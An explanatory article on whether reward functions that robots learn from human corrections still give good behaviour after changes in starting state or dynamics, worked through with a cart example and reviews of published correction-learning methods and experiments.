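# Whether a reward function learned from human corrections transfers to new starting states and changed dynamics

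## The question and a worked example with a cart

Reward learning is the branch of robotics and machine learning that tries to infer from people's actions what they want a machine to do. A person can demonstrate a task or choose the better of two attempts. They can also correct the robot as it works, by pushing its arm or pressing a key to change what it is doing. The robot can treat a correction as evidence of what the person wants, since the person presumably prefers the motion after the correction to the motion before it. From a number of corrections, the robot can infer a reward function, a rule that scores states and actions, and then search for the behaviour with the highest score.

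People correct a robot that starts from certain positions, carries a certain load, and has a certain amount of friction in its joints. Later it will start somewhere else or pick up something twice as heavy, and people would rather not repeat their corrections. A robot that had learned what the person was trying to achieve could work out suitable behaviour for itself. Whether a reward function learned from corrections allows this depends on what exactly the robot learned, which can be hard to tell by watching it.

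### States, policies and rewards

Most work on the subject describes the robot and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. The state is whatever affects what happens next, such as the position and speed of a cart. The action is what the robot chooses at each moment, such as a force. The dynamics determine how the state and action produce the next state, and they include masses, lengths and friction. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state. The reward function scores states and actions, and the best policy collects the most reward over time. Control engineers usually reverse the sign and minimise a cost function instead.

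A separate score for every possible state and action would be a great deal to learn from a few corrections, so researchers often build the reward from a handful of measured quantities. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Here s is the state and a is the action. Each φ is a feature, a quantity such as an angle or the effort of a motor, and each w is a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts. Once someone has chosen the features, learning the reward means finding the weights. Only their proportions matter, so doubling all of them does not change the best policy. The survey describes a well-known application in which researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a real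 remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

Researchers have hoped that learned rewards would transfer for about as long as the field has existed. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, the reverse of finding behaviour that suits a known reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their reason for wanting the reward and not just the policy: the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) still gives nearly the same main reason for learning rewards, whether from demonstrations or comparisons.

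Arora and Doshi argue that a policy ties actions to states on the assumption that those actions will have their usual effects. If the effects change even slightly, for instance because the noise in the dynamics is different, the policy is probably unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward contains no information about the effects of actions, so in their view it still applies after the change. If the new environment contains new states, the reward may only need to be extended to cover them, whereas the policy might have to be discarded.

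This argument is persuasive, but it combines a claim about policies with a claim about rewards, and both need qualifying. Some policies still work well after large changes in the dynamics; the cart below has one that loses only 3% when the mass doubles. The claim about rewards is true of the actual reward behind the person's corrections, but the robot has only an estimate of it, fitted to feedback from one set of conditions. The true reward leaves out the effects of actions, but the argument doesn't show that the estimate does too.

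### What a robot can take from its teacher

At a minimum, a robot can keep the motion itself, as an ordered list of actions. Replaying that list is open-loop control. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, contrast it with closed-loop control, in which the action depends on the current state as well as the time. In their example, a robot crosses a grid towards a goal. In still air, a fixed series of moves and a policy take the robot along the same path. If wind pushes the robot upward, the fixed series continues unchanged and misses the goal, while the policy provides a move for the robot's new square.

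A robot can also copy the policy. The usual method is behaviour cloning, which fits a function from states to actions using recorded state-action pairs. Or the robot can try to learn a reward that represents the objective behind the behaviour, and derive a policy from that reward. Watching the robot under the conditions in which it learned often won't show which of these it has done, because a recording, a copied policy and a learned objective may all produce the same movement there.

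The conditions can change in two ways, which expose different faults in what a robot has learned. The robot can begin in a new starting state while the physics stays the same, or the dynamics can change, as when a robot arm picks up a heavier object. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), who study learning from demonstrations in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "dynamics" to cover both the distribution of starting states and the law of motion. This is convenient for their mathematics, and the two kinds of change do occur together in a laboratory. They point out that initial placement, mass and friction are all easy to vary, while a skilled human's demonstrations are hard to obtain. A cart whose state is a single number is enough to show how the faults differ.

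### A cart and a person with a preference

A cart stands on a straight track at position x. At each step the robot gives it a push u, and the cart, which has mass m, moves by u/m and then stops. The person wants the cart at position zero but dislikes hard pushing, so the reward for each step is −(x² + u²). Its two features, x² and u², have equal weights. The total reward is the sum over infinitely many steps.

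The person teaches with a cart of mass 1. Suppose some method has turned the corrections into a reward, and the cart now moves exactly as the person wants. What rule is the cart following?

Write V(x) for the lowest total cost the robot can achieve from position x. If the cart started twice as far away and the robot doubled every push, every later position would double as well, and each squared term would be four times as large. So V(x) must have the form Px² for some fixed number P. Now consider a single push. It costs x² + u² at once and leaves the cart at x + u, and the best continuation from there costs P(x + u)². The robot should choose u to minimise

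x² + u² + P(x + u)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u + P(x + u) = 0, so the best push is u = −Px/(1 + P). With that push, the whole expression comes to x²(1 + P/(1 + P)). This has to equal Px², because P already stood for the lowest cost. Hence P = 1 + P/(1 + P), which simplifies to P² = P + 1. The positive solution is (1 + √5)/2, or 1.618, the golden ratio. The best rule is then

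u = −(1.618/2.618)x = −0.618x,

and the cost from a starting position x₀ is 1.618x₀². Each push removes 61.8% of the remaining distance. Going straight to zero in a single push would cost 2x₀², since the squared effort makes one large push dearer than several smaller ones.

The same steps work for any mass. The cart lands at x + u/m instead of x + u, the equation for P becomes P² = P + m², and the solution is

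P = (1 + √(1 + 4m²))/2, with best push u = −(m/P)x.

These are a one-dimensional case of the linear quadratic regulator, the standard theory of linear systems with squared costs. They agree with Gammelli and colleagues' general formulas for discrete time.

### A new starting position

During teaching, the cart starts at x = 1. Its pushes are −0.618, −0.236, −0.090, −0.034 and so on, and its positions are 1, 0.382, 0.146, 0.056 and so on down to zero. The pushes add up to −1, the total needed to move a cart of mass 1 from x = 1 to the origin.

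If the cart starts at x = 2 instead, a robot that kept only the recording replays the same pushes, and the cart again travels a distance of 1. It goes to 1.382, then 1.146, then 1.056, and settles at 1, where it adds a cost of 1 at every step, so the total cost grows without limit.

A robot that copied the rule u = −0.618x does not have this problem. From x = 2 its pushes are −1.236, −0.472 and so on, each twice the recorded one, and the total cost is 1.618 × 4 = 6.472. A robot that learned the true reward and optimises it again from the new start arrives at the same rule, so its total cost is the same. No lower cost is possible, because the rule is optimal from every position at mass 1.

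Testing a robot from a new starting position therefore shows whether it has merely copied a motion, but can't show whether it has merely copied a rule. Success from the new position doesn't establish that the robot has learned the person's objective, because it may have learned only the number 0.618.

However, real robots rarely copy a policy exactly. The rule above is a straight line through the origin, so two or three recorded pushes would determine it if the robot's policy were restricted to such lines. A flexible function such as a neural network has no such constraint to guide it away from the recorded states. Gammelli and colleagues describe how this leads to covariate shift, in which small errors carry a cloned policy into states that the expert seldom or never visited. The policy has little data to guide it there, so the errors build up.

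Suppose a policy follows u = −0.618x when the cart is between 0 and 1, and repeats the push for x = 1, which is −0.618, anywhere farther out. It matches every recorded action. From x = 2, however, it needs two pushes of −0.618 to bring the cart back into the familiar range, at 0.764, and its total penalty is 7.618 when 6.472 was achievable, about 18% more. A new starting state can thus reveal a bad copy of a policy. The copy fails because of limited coverage, the range of states and actions about which the feedback carried information. A learned reward can fail for the same reason. If no correction bore on positions beyond 1, the robot's score for them is also an extrapolation.

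### A new mass

If the cart starts at x = 1 again but has a different mass, replaying the recorded pushes no longer brings it to rest at the origin. The pushes still add up to −1, so a cart of mass 2 stops at 0.5, a cart of mass 0.5 passes through the origin and stops at −1, and a cart of mass 0.25 stops at −3.

The copied rule does better, by an amount that depends on the mass. Under u = −0.618x, each step costs x² + 0.382x², or 1.382x², and multiplies the position by c = 1 − 0.618/m. If c is between −1 and 1, the costs shrink with each step, and from x = 1 they add up to 1.382/(1 − c²). The table compares this total with the lowest possible cost, which is P for that mass.

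| Mass | Best rule for this mass | Cost of the best rule | Position after one push of the copied rule | Cost of the copied rule | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | u = −0.781x | 2.562 | 0.691 | 2.645 | 3% |
| 1 (taught) | u = −0.618x | 1.618 | 0.382 | 1.618 | none |
| 0.5 | u = −0.414x | 1.207 | −0.236 | 1.464 | 21% |
| 0.25 | u = −0.236x | 1.059 | −1.472 | grows without limit | unbounded |

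With the heavier cart, the copied pushes are too gentle. The cart still reaches the origin, but more slowly, and the loss stays below 12% however heavy the cart becomes. With the cart of mass 0.5, the pushes are too strong, so the cart overshoots the origin on the first push and again, by less, on the next. At mass 0.25, each push leaves the cart farther from the origin than it was before, and its positions run 1, −1.47, 2.17, −3.19 and so on. Below a mass of 0.309, which is half of 0.618, the cart never settles under this rule.

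Adding weight to a robot may therefore give a quite different impression of the same copied policy than removing weight, at least in a system like this one. The example also shows why Arora and Doshi's remark about slight changes should be interpreted carefully. A policy that responds to the current state can tolerate a good deal of error in the dynamics, so a modest loss after a change of mass does not show that anything more than a policy transferred.

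The robot with the true reward can reach the figures in the third column, but it needs more than the reward. To get from −(x² + u²) to u = −0.236x, it has to know that the mass is now 0.25, or find out by practice. If it still plans for a mass of 1, it will derive u = −0.618x from the correct reward and send the light cart off down the track. Retraining means finding a new policy for the test conditions by optimising the learned reward. When retraining goes badly, the fault may lie in the planning or the practice rather than in the reward.

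The loss in the table is a form of regret, which is how much worse a behaviour scores under the true reward than the best possible behaviour. The copied rule's regret is about 0.08 at mass 2 and about 0.26 at mass 0.5. Arora and Doshi recommend a measure of the same kind for rewards learned from demonstrations. They prefer it to comparing the rewards' numbers directly, because two rewards with quite different numbers can lead to the same behaviour, and to counting the states in which two policies differ, because a single wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task.

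### A reward that is only a copy

Up to this point the learned reward has been the person's own. Suppose instead that the robot, having received its corrections at mass 1, came away with this one:

−2.618(u + 0.618x)²

A square is never negative, so this score is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when u = −0.618x. A robot that maximizes its total score must therefore make exactly that push at every step. At mass 1, this is exactly the taught behaviour, so a robot retrained from scratch on this reward would behave as taught whether it started from x = 2 or x = 200.

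As long as the mass is 1, the learned reward also penalizes each mistake by the amount that the mistake adds to the true cost. If the robot leaves the cart at x = 1 for one step and follows the best rule from then on, the true cost is 1 + 1.618 = 2.618, which is 1 more than necessary, and the penalty under the learned reward is 2.618 × 0.618² = 1. If the robot instead pushes the cart straight to zero, the true cost is 2, which is 0.382 more than necessary, and the penalty is 2.618 × 0.382² = 0.382.

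The reward formula stays the same when the cart's mass changes. At any position x, the robot can apply the push −0.618x and receive the maximum reward of zero, so optimising this reward yields the old rule at every mass. At a mass of 0.25, the cart swings out to −1.47, 2.17 and −3.19 while the robot receives the maximum reward at each step. Better optimisation would not help, and neither would telling the robot the new mass. All of the results in the last two columns of the table apply to this robot, even though it learned a reward function and optimised it without error.

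Multiplied out, the learned reward is −x² − 2.618u² − 3.236xu. This is an ordinary weighted sum of features, with the product xu as a third feature, and nothing about its form looks wrong. A designer could have excluded xu by allowing only x² and u², but would have had to know beforehand which features the person cares about. The weights depend on the cart's mass during teaching, because the formula is the true reward plus potential shaping (a term that depends only on the change in some function of the state), calculated for a cart of mass 1. The learned reward is therefore entangled, meaning that it includes facts about the dynamics during teaching and so leads to the wrong behaviour under other dynamics.

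*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that, under certain assumptions, a common method of learning from people's preferences produces an approximation of a function of this kind. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that for any linear rule that brings a linear discrete-time system to rest, there is a positive-definite quadratic cost (one that is above zero everywhere except at the target with no push) for which that rule is optimal. Finding a cost that explains the taught pushes is therefore weak evidence that the person had this cost in mind.

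Ng and Russell recognised the general difficulty from the start. They called it degeneracy, meaning that many different rewards can make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is one example, since it makes all policies equally good. They proposed choosing rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. This rules out the zero reward but does not obviously rule out the entangled one, which at mass 1 penalises every departure from the taught rule as much as the true reward does.

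To tell the two rewards apart by behaviour, an experimenter has to change the cart's mass, let the robot retrain on its learned reward under the new mass, and judge the result by the person's true cost. The choice of mass matters because the entangled reward leads to a cost only 3% above the best at mass 2, a difference that noise in a real robot could easily hide, while at mass 0.25 the cart leaves the track. For a wide class of models of how demonstrators behave, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no general guarantee that a reward learned under one set of dynamics has the right optimal policies under another, even when the two are nearly the same.

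## How corrections become a reward function

A correction changes one motion at one moment, but a reward function has to score every state the robot might reach and every action it might take. Inferring a reward function from corrections therefore requires an assumption about why the person intervened. Most methods assume only that the person preferred the corrected motion. They differ in what they compute from that preference and in how much of the final reward comes from the designer's initial guess.

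### Moving the weights towards the corrected motion

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, taught a Baxter robot to move groceries through a checkout. The robot sampled trajectories and ranked them by its current reward. The person then either clicked on the first trajectory in the list that was better than the top one, or moved the arm by hand to correct a single waypoint. Researchers call this coactive learning. The person only has to show a better trajectory, not the best one, which is an advantage when the arm has many joints.

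Write Φ(ξ) for the feature totals of a trajectory ξ, meaning each feature added up over all the steps. If ξ is the planned trajectory and ξ′ the corrected one, the robot changes its weights by the difference:

w ← w + Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)

If the corrected trajectory keeps a knife farther from nearby people than the original trajectory does, the weight on that distance increases. A feature's weight does not change if its total is the same in both trajectories.

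Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, adapted this rule for a person pushing a moving robot arm. In their example, the arm carries a mug too high above a table and the person pushes it down. An ordinary compliant controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns to the old path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. Their robot instead updates its reward weights and replans the rest of the motion.

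The update needs two complete trajectories, though, and a push lasts only a moment. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore extend it:

ξ′ = ξ + μA⁻¹U

Here U is a list that holds the push at the moment it happened and zeros at every other time. The number μ sets the size of the change, and the matrix A sets its shape. A is based on acceleration, which spreads the push smoothly. Suppose a path has fixed ends and five points in between, and A adds up squared accelerations. A push that moves the middle point by 10 cm then moves its neighbours by 8.4 cm and the outer two points by 4.7 cm. This is the smoothest change, as measured by A, that moves the middle point by 10 cm. The robot therefore learns from a trajectory that the person never showed it. If the person wanted the mug lower for just an instant, the robot still learns to keep it lower before and after.

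Their model of the person is probabilistic. The better the resulting trajectory scores, the likelier the person is to choose a given push, with a deduction for effort. The robot also starts with a guess at the weights, w₀, and treats weights far from it as less probable. After some approximations, the most probable weights are

w = w₀ + α Σ (Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)),

with one term in the sum for each correction and a step size α.

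In the worked example with the cart, suppose the robot starts with reward weights of −1 on x² and −2 on u², so that effort counts twice as much as position. Its best rule at mass 1 is u = −0.5x. From x = 1, the total of x² is 1.333 and the total of u² is 0.333. The person weighs the two equally and corrects the motion to the one they want, which has totals of 1.171 and 0.447. The differences are −0.163 and +0.114, so with α = 1 the weights become −1.163 and −1.886. Effort now counts 1.62 times as much as position. Further corrections can bring the ratio closer to 1, but learning stops once the robot moves as the person wants, because the person then makes no more corrections.

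Now give the robot xu as a third feature. At mass 1 the cart's next position is x + u, and

(x + u)² − x² = u² + 2xu.

Over any run that starts at 1 and ends at the origin, the left side adds up to −1, so the total of u² + 2xu is also −1, whether the run is planned or corrected. The person's reward and the entangled reward, −x² − 2.618u² − 3.236xu, differ by −1.618(u² + 2xu), so both give the same difference in score between any two of these runs. Corrections at mass 1 therefore cannot be used to tell the two rewards apart, however many there are. Which of the equivalent rewards the robot learns depends on its starting weights and the path its updates take. At another mass, a different combination has a constant total, so corrections there could begin to separate the two rewards.

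Jain and colleagues prove that if each correction captures, on average, at least a fixed fraction of the improvement still available, the average regret over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. This guarantee concerns behaviour, so the learned weights may settle on any values that produce good trajectories.

They also tested how well the weights transferred to new tasks. After training on some checkout tasks, the robot faced others with a new object, new surroundings or both. The new surroundings included different starting locations. The robot ranked trajectories better from the start than an untrained robot did, though the untrained one caught up as it received more feedback. Tasks with both a new object and new surroundings were the hardest. The features probably explain much of the transfer, because they described objects by properties such as fragile, sharp or hot, so what the robot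 learned about one fragile object could apply to another. However, the robot was only choosing among paths, so the result provides little evidence about whether the weights would transfer after a change of mass.

Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people correct an arm that was carrying a cup. In each task, the reward had two features, speed and the one that needed correcting. When the robot learned from the corrections, participants used less force and spent less time pushing than when it returned to its old path, and the motion came closer to the intended one. The researchers wanted the robot to finish its current task properly and left open how and when it should apply the learned objective to a new one.

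### Comparing each attempt with the last

*Simultaneous Learning of Objective Function and Policy from Interactive Teaching* (Celemin and Kober, 2019) presents SOAP, a method that trains a policy and a reward function at the same time from different kinds of feedback. SOAP does not use planning, so the robot needs no model of its own dynamics.

While the robot acts, the person can correct it by signaling that an action should have been larger or smaller, without saying by how much. The robot treats the signal as an error of a fixed size in that direction and adjusts its policy. A second function learns to predict the person's signals and sets the size of the adjustment, so the adjustments grow where the person keeps giving the same correction.

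The reward learns from whole episodes. After episode j, with trajectory ζⱼ, the person says whether it went better than the one before (pⱼ = 1) or worse (pⱼ = −1). The robot then updates the reward weights:

w ← w + α(Φ(ζⱼ) − Φ(ζⱼ₋₁))pⱼ

The corrections thus affect the reward only through the trajectories they lead to. Strictly speaking, the reward rests on preferences between successive attempts.

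Suppose the teaching goes well and every episode beats the last, so every p is 1. Three updates add

α[(Φ(ζ₁) − Φ(ζ₀)) + (Φ(ζ₂) − Φ(ζ₁)) + (Φ(ζ₃) − Φ(ζ₂))].

Φ(ζ₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does Φ(ζ₂). They cancel, which leaves α(Φ(ζ₃) − Φ(ζ₀)). The same cancellation happens for any number of episodes n:

w = w₀ + α(Φ(ζₙ) − Φ(ζ₀))

If the person judges each episode better than the one before, only the first and last episodes affect the learned reward. Twenty small improvements produce the same reward as one large one if they begin and end with the same feature totals. Celemin and Kober do not mention this, but it follows from their update. If the person judges only episode k worse, the sum gains an extra −2α(Φ(ζₖ) − Φ(ζₖ₋₁)), which moves the weights away from that episode's change in features.

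When every episode improves, the reward is therefore a contrast between an early failure and a late success, and it depends on how the first attempt failed. In the cart example, the features are x² and u², and the starting weights are zero, as in the published algorithm. If the first episode followed the timid rule u = −0.5x and the last was what the person wanted, the weights with α = 1 are −0.163 on x² and +0.114 on u². The robot now earns reward for effort, because the last episode used more of it than the first. A robot retrained on this reward could swing the cart between 1 and −1 forever, with pushes of size 2, and gain 0.293 at every step. If the first episode had been too forceful, both signs would be reversed, and the robot could earn reward by leaving the cart away from the origin.

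The updates in the previous section can go wrong in the same way after a single correction, but with those updates the robot acts on its current reward, so the person sees the consequences and can correct them. SOAP does not use its reward during the teaching episodes, so a person could teach an excellent policy without ever seeing what the reward would lead a robot to do.

Celemin and Kober used features that suited the method better than x² and u² do. In one task, a robot arm kept a camera pointed at a moving object, and the features described the object's position in the image. The learned reward was correctly high at the centre of the image, but it also had three valleys where the object had appeared while it paused and the slow early policies lagged behind. The corners of the image, which the robot had not encountered during teaching, scored higher than the valleys. A contrast between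 late and early episodes would produce this pattern. Policies trained on SOAP's rewards still did about as well overall as those trained on hand-designed rewards.

### Cutting away the weights that a correction rules out

As the robot approaches the desired motion, the range of pushes that improve its motion shrinks, so a person can easily push in the right direction but too hard. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) therefore use only the direction of a correction, not its size.

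Let J(u, w) be the cost of a planned sequence of actions u under cost weights w, and let w* be the person's own weights. Jin and colleagues assume that a correction a satisfies

⟨−∇J(u, w*), a⟩ > 0.

The gradient ∇J gives the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so the condition means that a very small step along the correction would lower the person's cost. Half of all possible directions meet this condition, however close the robot already is to the desired motion.

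Since the cost is a weighted sum of features, its gradient depends linearly on the weights. The condition therefore becomes a linear inequality,

⟨h, w*⟩ + b < 0,

and the robot can calculate h and b from its plan, its model of the dynamics and the correction. The inequality picks out a half-space of possible weights, and the robot discards everything outside it. The boundary always passes through the robot's current guess. For those weights the plan is already optimal, so a very small change makes the cost neither better nor worse.

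Suppose the person's cost for the cart is x² + θu², and the robot knows only that the weight θ is between 0 and 4. It guesses 2, which gives the rule u = −0.5x. At x = 1 the person adds a small push towards the origin, and then the robot resumes its rule. The true cost falls at a rate of ⅔(2 − θ) per unit of extra push, so the push helps only if θ is below 2. The robot therefore discards the upper half of the range and tries 1 next.

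With several weights, correcting a guess near the edge of the remaining region may remove only a small part of that region. Jin and colleagues therefore use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region as the next guess. With r weights, each correction then leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume, whatever its direction, so k corrections leave at most (1 − 1/r)^k. For four weights, that is at most 5.6% after ten corrections and 0.3% after twenty.

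A small volume doesn't guarantee accurate weights, though. A region can be thin but long, and the true weights may lie anywhere along it. For example, if the cart with the extra feature xu has mass 1 and its planned run ends at the origin, no correction to that run cuts across the line between the person's reward and the entangled one. The region would get narrower around that line but no shorter.

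The cuts are also permanent, so if a correction points the wrong way, the robot loses the true weights for good. An update that moves the weights a little at a time can recover from such an error. Jin and colleagues allow for some noise by averaging several corrections before each cut, so only the average has to point the right way.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to safety constraints, which are limits the robot must respect whatever its task, in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*. (MPC, or model predictive control, means planning a short way ahead and replanning at every step.) The robot knows its task's cost function but not the constraint. The researchers assume that a correction improves some mixture of cost and safety, with safety counting for more as the safety margin shrinks, and that the person intervenes while the robot is still safe. Each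 assumption yields a half-space, so every correction makes two cuts.

Xie and colleagues' guarantee avoids the needle problem by not requiring the exact weights. They assume that the person would accept any constraint within some small ball. The cuts never touch this ball, so the remaining region can't become smaller than the ball. The robot must therefore find an acceptable constraint within a certain number of corrections, which they calculate. If it reaches that number without success, it reports that no constraint of the assumed form fits. An acceptable constraint is still only one that gives the person no reason to intervene, which may depend on the situations they have watched.

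### The right motion with the wrong weights

Jin and colleagues compared their method with the feature-difference update on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up from a hanging position. The cost had four features, each with a true weight of 0.5: the angle, its square, the squared angular speed and the squared torque. A program generated the corrections from the true cost, at random moments and in three sizes.

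The directional method found the true weights with all three correction sizes. With the two larger sizes, the feature-difference update settled on wrong weights, even though its regret and trajectory error (the distance between its motion and the desired one) fell to zero. With the largest corrections, both errors then rose sharply after about 30 iterations, probably because the corrections were by then too big for a motion so close to the target. The smallest corrections avoided this but made learning slow.

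So an ordinary correction method can learn a reward that reproduces the taught motion exactly but differs from the person's reward. It is unknown whether the difference would have mattered under other conditions, because every run began with the pendulum hanging at rest, and its mass and length never changed. The wrong weights might have worked well from another starting angle or failed badly with a heavier pendulum, and the weight error alone is not enough to tell which.

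Even with directional corrections, the trajectory error vanished before the weight error did, after about 10 iterations compared with about 20. The program kept correcting a motion that was already almost perfect, but a person would probably have stopped once the motion looked good, while the weights were still wrong.

The seventeen volunteers in the user study did stop early. They used a keyboard to teach a simulated arm to get round an obstacle and a simulated quadrotor to fly through a gate. With the directional method, they succeeded in 98% of rounds with the arm and 94% with the quadrotor, compared with 80% and 82% for the feature-difference update. A successful round took an average of 3.7 corrections with the arm and 3.3 with the quadrotor, compared with 11.2 and 12.2 for the feature-difference update. Success meant getting past the obstacle or through the gate with the same starting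 position and dynamics as during teaching.

Three or four corrections can't determine much. The arm's cost function had five weights, and the guarantee for four corrections allows as much as 41% of the original region to remain. Jin and colleagues list the weights from one successful round of each game. In both rounds, the weight on effort stays at 0.25 throughout, which is the midpoint of the range they had allowed. The participants had taught the robot where to go, but the weight on effort was still the designers' guess. On the cart, that weight helped determine how the best rule changed with the mass.

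The arm's other features were its two joint angles and their squares, none of which measured the distance to the obstacle. The learned reward therefore favoured a route that missed the obstacle where it stood. If someone had moved the obstacle into that route, the reward would not have led the robot to go round it.

### Corrections that no available reward explains

The updates described so far mostly assume that some setting of the weights expresses what the person wants. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) study the case where none does in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. In one example, an arm carries a cup, and the robot can learn only how much the person cares about the cup's distance from the table. The person pushes the arm to keep the cup upright. The robot has no feature for tilt, but the push also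 changes the cup's height, so with the feature-difference update the robot learns a preference about height that the person never meant to teach. The arm starts to oscillate.

The way the person pushes offers a clue. The robot can work out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compare it with the actual one. Bobu and colleagues turn the comparison into a measure of confidence:

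β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ is a constant that sets how heavily effort is penalized. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes mostly straight down and wastes little effort, so β, the robot's confidence, is high. Someone correcting the tilt spends most of their effort on movements that barely affect the height. If a push of size 3 would have been enough, the difference in squares is 1.24 for an actual push of 3.2 and 16 for a push of 5, so the robot's confidence is about a thirteenth as high for the larger push.

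The researchers collected corrections whose purpose they knew and used them to estimate the probability that a correction with a given β concerns a feature the robot has. The robot then scales its update according to this probability, so the weights change almost as much as before when it can explain the correction and hardly at all when it can't.

In a study with 12 people, the robot lacked the relevant feature in two of the four tasks. The scaled update led to significantly lower regret than the ordinary one in those two tasks, and the updates did not differ significantly in the other two. The scaled update can't teach a robot with no feature for tilt to hold a cup upright, but it does keep a correction about tilt from distorting what the robot has learned about height. Otherwise, the robot would carry that distortion into the next task.

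A correlation between features can make the check fail. Bobu and colleagues found this with demonstrations rather than corrections. They asked people to guide the cup along a path away from their own bodies, and the robot again had no feature for this. Some paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The mistake may do no harm while the person and the laptop stay where they are. If somebody moves the laptop, the robot will keep away from its new position and may bring the cup close to the person.

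Adding features makes such mistakes harder to detect, because the more rewards a robot can represent, the more likely one of them is to fit the person's input for the wrong reason. Bobu and colleagues expect that only a larger and more varied set of inputs can expose the error, since a wrong reward that fits one correction is less likely to fit them all.

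## The cart-pole and robot-arm tests of a reward taught by corrections

A reward that fits the corrections for the wrong reasons may go unnoticed until a robot trains on it under other conditions. Celemin and Kober ran this kind of test on SOAP, their method for learning a policy from corrections and a reward from comparisons between successive attempts. They changed the starting state and then the masses in a simulated cart-pole balancing task, and disabled two joints on a real robot arm. Their experiments are probably the most direct test so far of whether a reward taught through corrections transfers.

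### Teaching from two fixed starts

In the cart-pole task, a pole is hinged to a cart, and the robot keeps it upright by pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The score is the number of steps the pole stays up, up to a maximum of 5,000.

In the first round of teaching, every episode began with the cart at rest in the centre and the pole upright, with an angular velocity of 0.01. The second round kept the reward weights from the first and began every episode with the pole's angular velocity at −0.6. Because every episode in a round started the same way, the teacher could learn to anticipate the first moments and correct the robot before the pole fell. Celemin and Kober knew that these fixed starts would make the policy sensitive to its starting state. They wanted a person to teach a couple of easy situations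 and the robot to learn the others by trial and error, using the learned reward.

The paper doesn't list the features of the cart-pole reward, but its algorithm stores only the states of each episode, so the reward probably had no term for effort. Episode length probably mattered too. When episodes improve steadily, SOAP's weights reflect only the contrast between the first and last episodes. If the first lasts 50 steps and the last lasts 5,000, nearly all of that contrast comes from the last. Suppose the features are never negative, for example bumps that each cover a small region of states. The reward is then high in the states the successful policy visited most, which in this task are near upright, and it keeps accumulating for as long as the pole stays up. Such a reward would suit a heavier pole almost as well as the original.

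### The rival rewards

Celemin and Kober compared SOAP's reward with three others. One was the engineered reward, meaning the task's original, hand-written one. The other two came from relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that normally learns from expert demonstrations and needs no model of the dynamics. It gives each recorded trajectory ζ a probability proportional to

Q(ζ) exp(w · Φ(ζ)),

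where Φ(ζ) stands for the trajectory's feature totals and Q(ζ) is a reference probability, set before the reward has any influence. The method looks for weights w that make the average features under these probabilities match the expert's. There was no expert here, so the final taught episode took the expert's place and the earlier episodes served as the other trajectories.

The ranked version of this method also uses the person's judgement of whether each episode was better or worse than the one before. The rank goes up by one if it was better and down by one if it was worse, and each episode's reference probability, Q, is proportional to its rank. After five attempts, each better than the last, the fifth has a reference probability of a third and the first has a fifteenth. The weights then mainly have to distinguish the final episode from the near misses, whereas without the ranking the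 early failures count for more.

### New starts and doubled masses

Celemin and Kober ran the retraining 50 times for each reward in each condition, with 1,000 episodes per run. They don't name the learning algorithm. The table gives the main results.

| Condition | Taught policy without retraining | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Same starts as in teaching | Good enough for the teacher to stop | SOAP and the ranked version reached about 80% of the engineered reward's result; the unranked version did worse |
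| New cart position | Could not balance the pole | From scratch, SOAP slightly beat the engineered reward |
| New cart velocity | Could not balance the pole | From scratch, the ranked version slightly beat the engineered reward |
| Pole twice as heavy | Pole fell at the beginning | SOAP and the ranked version beat the engineered reward; the unranked version did not |
| Cart twice as heavy | Pole fell at the beginning | Much the same, with a large lead over the engineered reward after a warm start |

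The cart-pole experiments included a change in the mass of both the cart and the pole. Celemin and Kober don't say how far the new starting positions and velocities were from the old ones, or what state the heavier cart and pole started from.

They also retrained with a warm start, beginning from the taught policy. This policy failed at first from the new starting states, but improved quickly and ended up performing much better than the policies trained from scratch. With the warm start, SOAP and the ranked version did more than 40% better than the unranked version.

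The warm start explains part of this success. A policy that can already catch a tipping pole in some states has a considerable advantage over an untrained one, as the gap between the warm and cold runs shows. But the warm start can't explain the lead over the unranked version if both began from the same taught policy, as seems to be the case. It also can't explain the results from scratch, where the robot had only the learned reward from its teacher. The heavier-cart result is harder to interpret because it is unclear whether the policy trained on the engineered reward also had a warm start. If it didn't, its large deficit may have had little to do with the quality of the rewards.

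### Beating the engineered reward

The learned reward beat the engineered one at the engineered task. If the engineered reward only counts the steps for which the pole stays up, no policy can score higher than the best policy for that reward, so the robots that trained on it cannot have reached that policy after 1,000 episodes.

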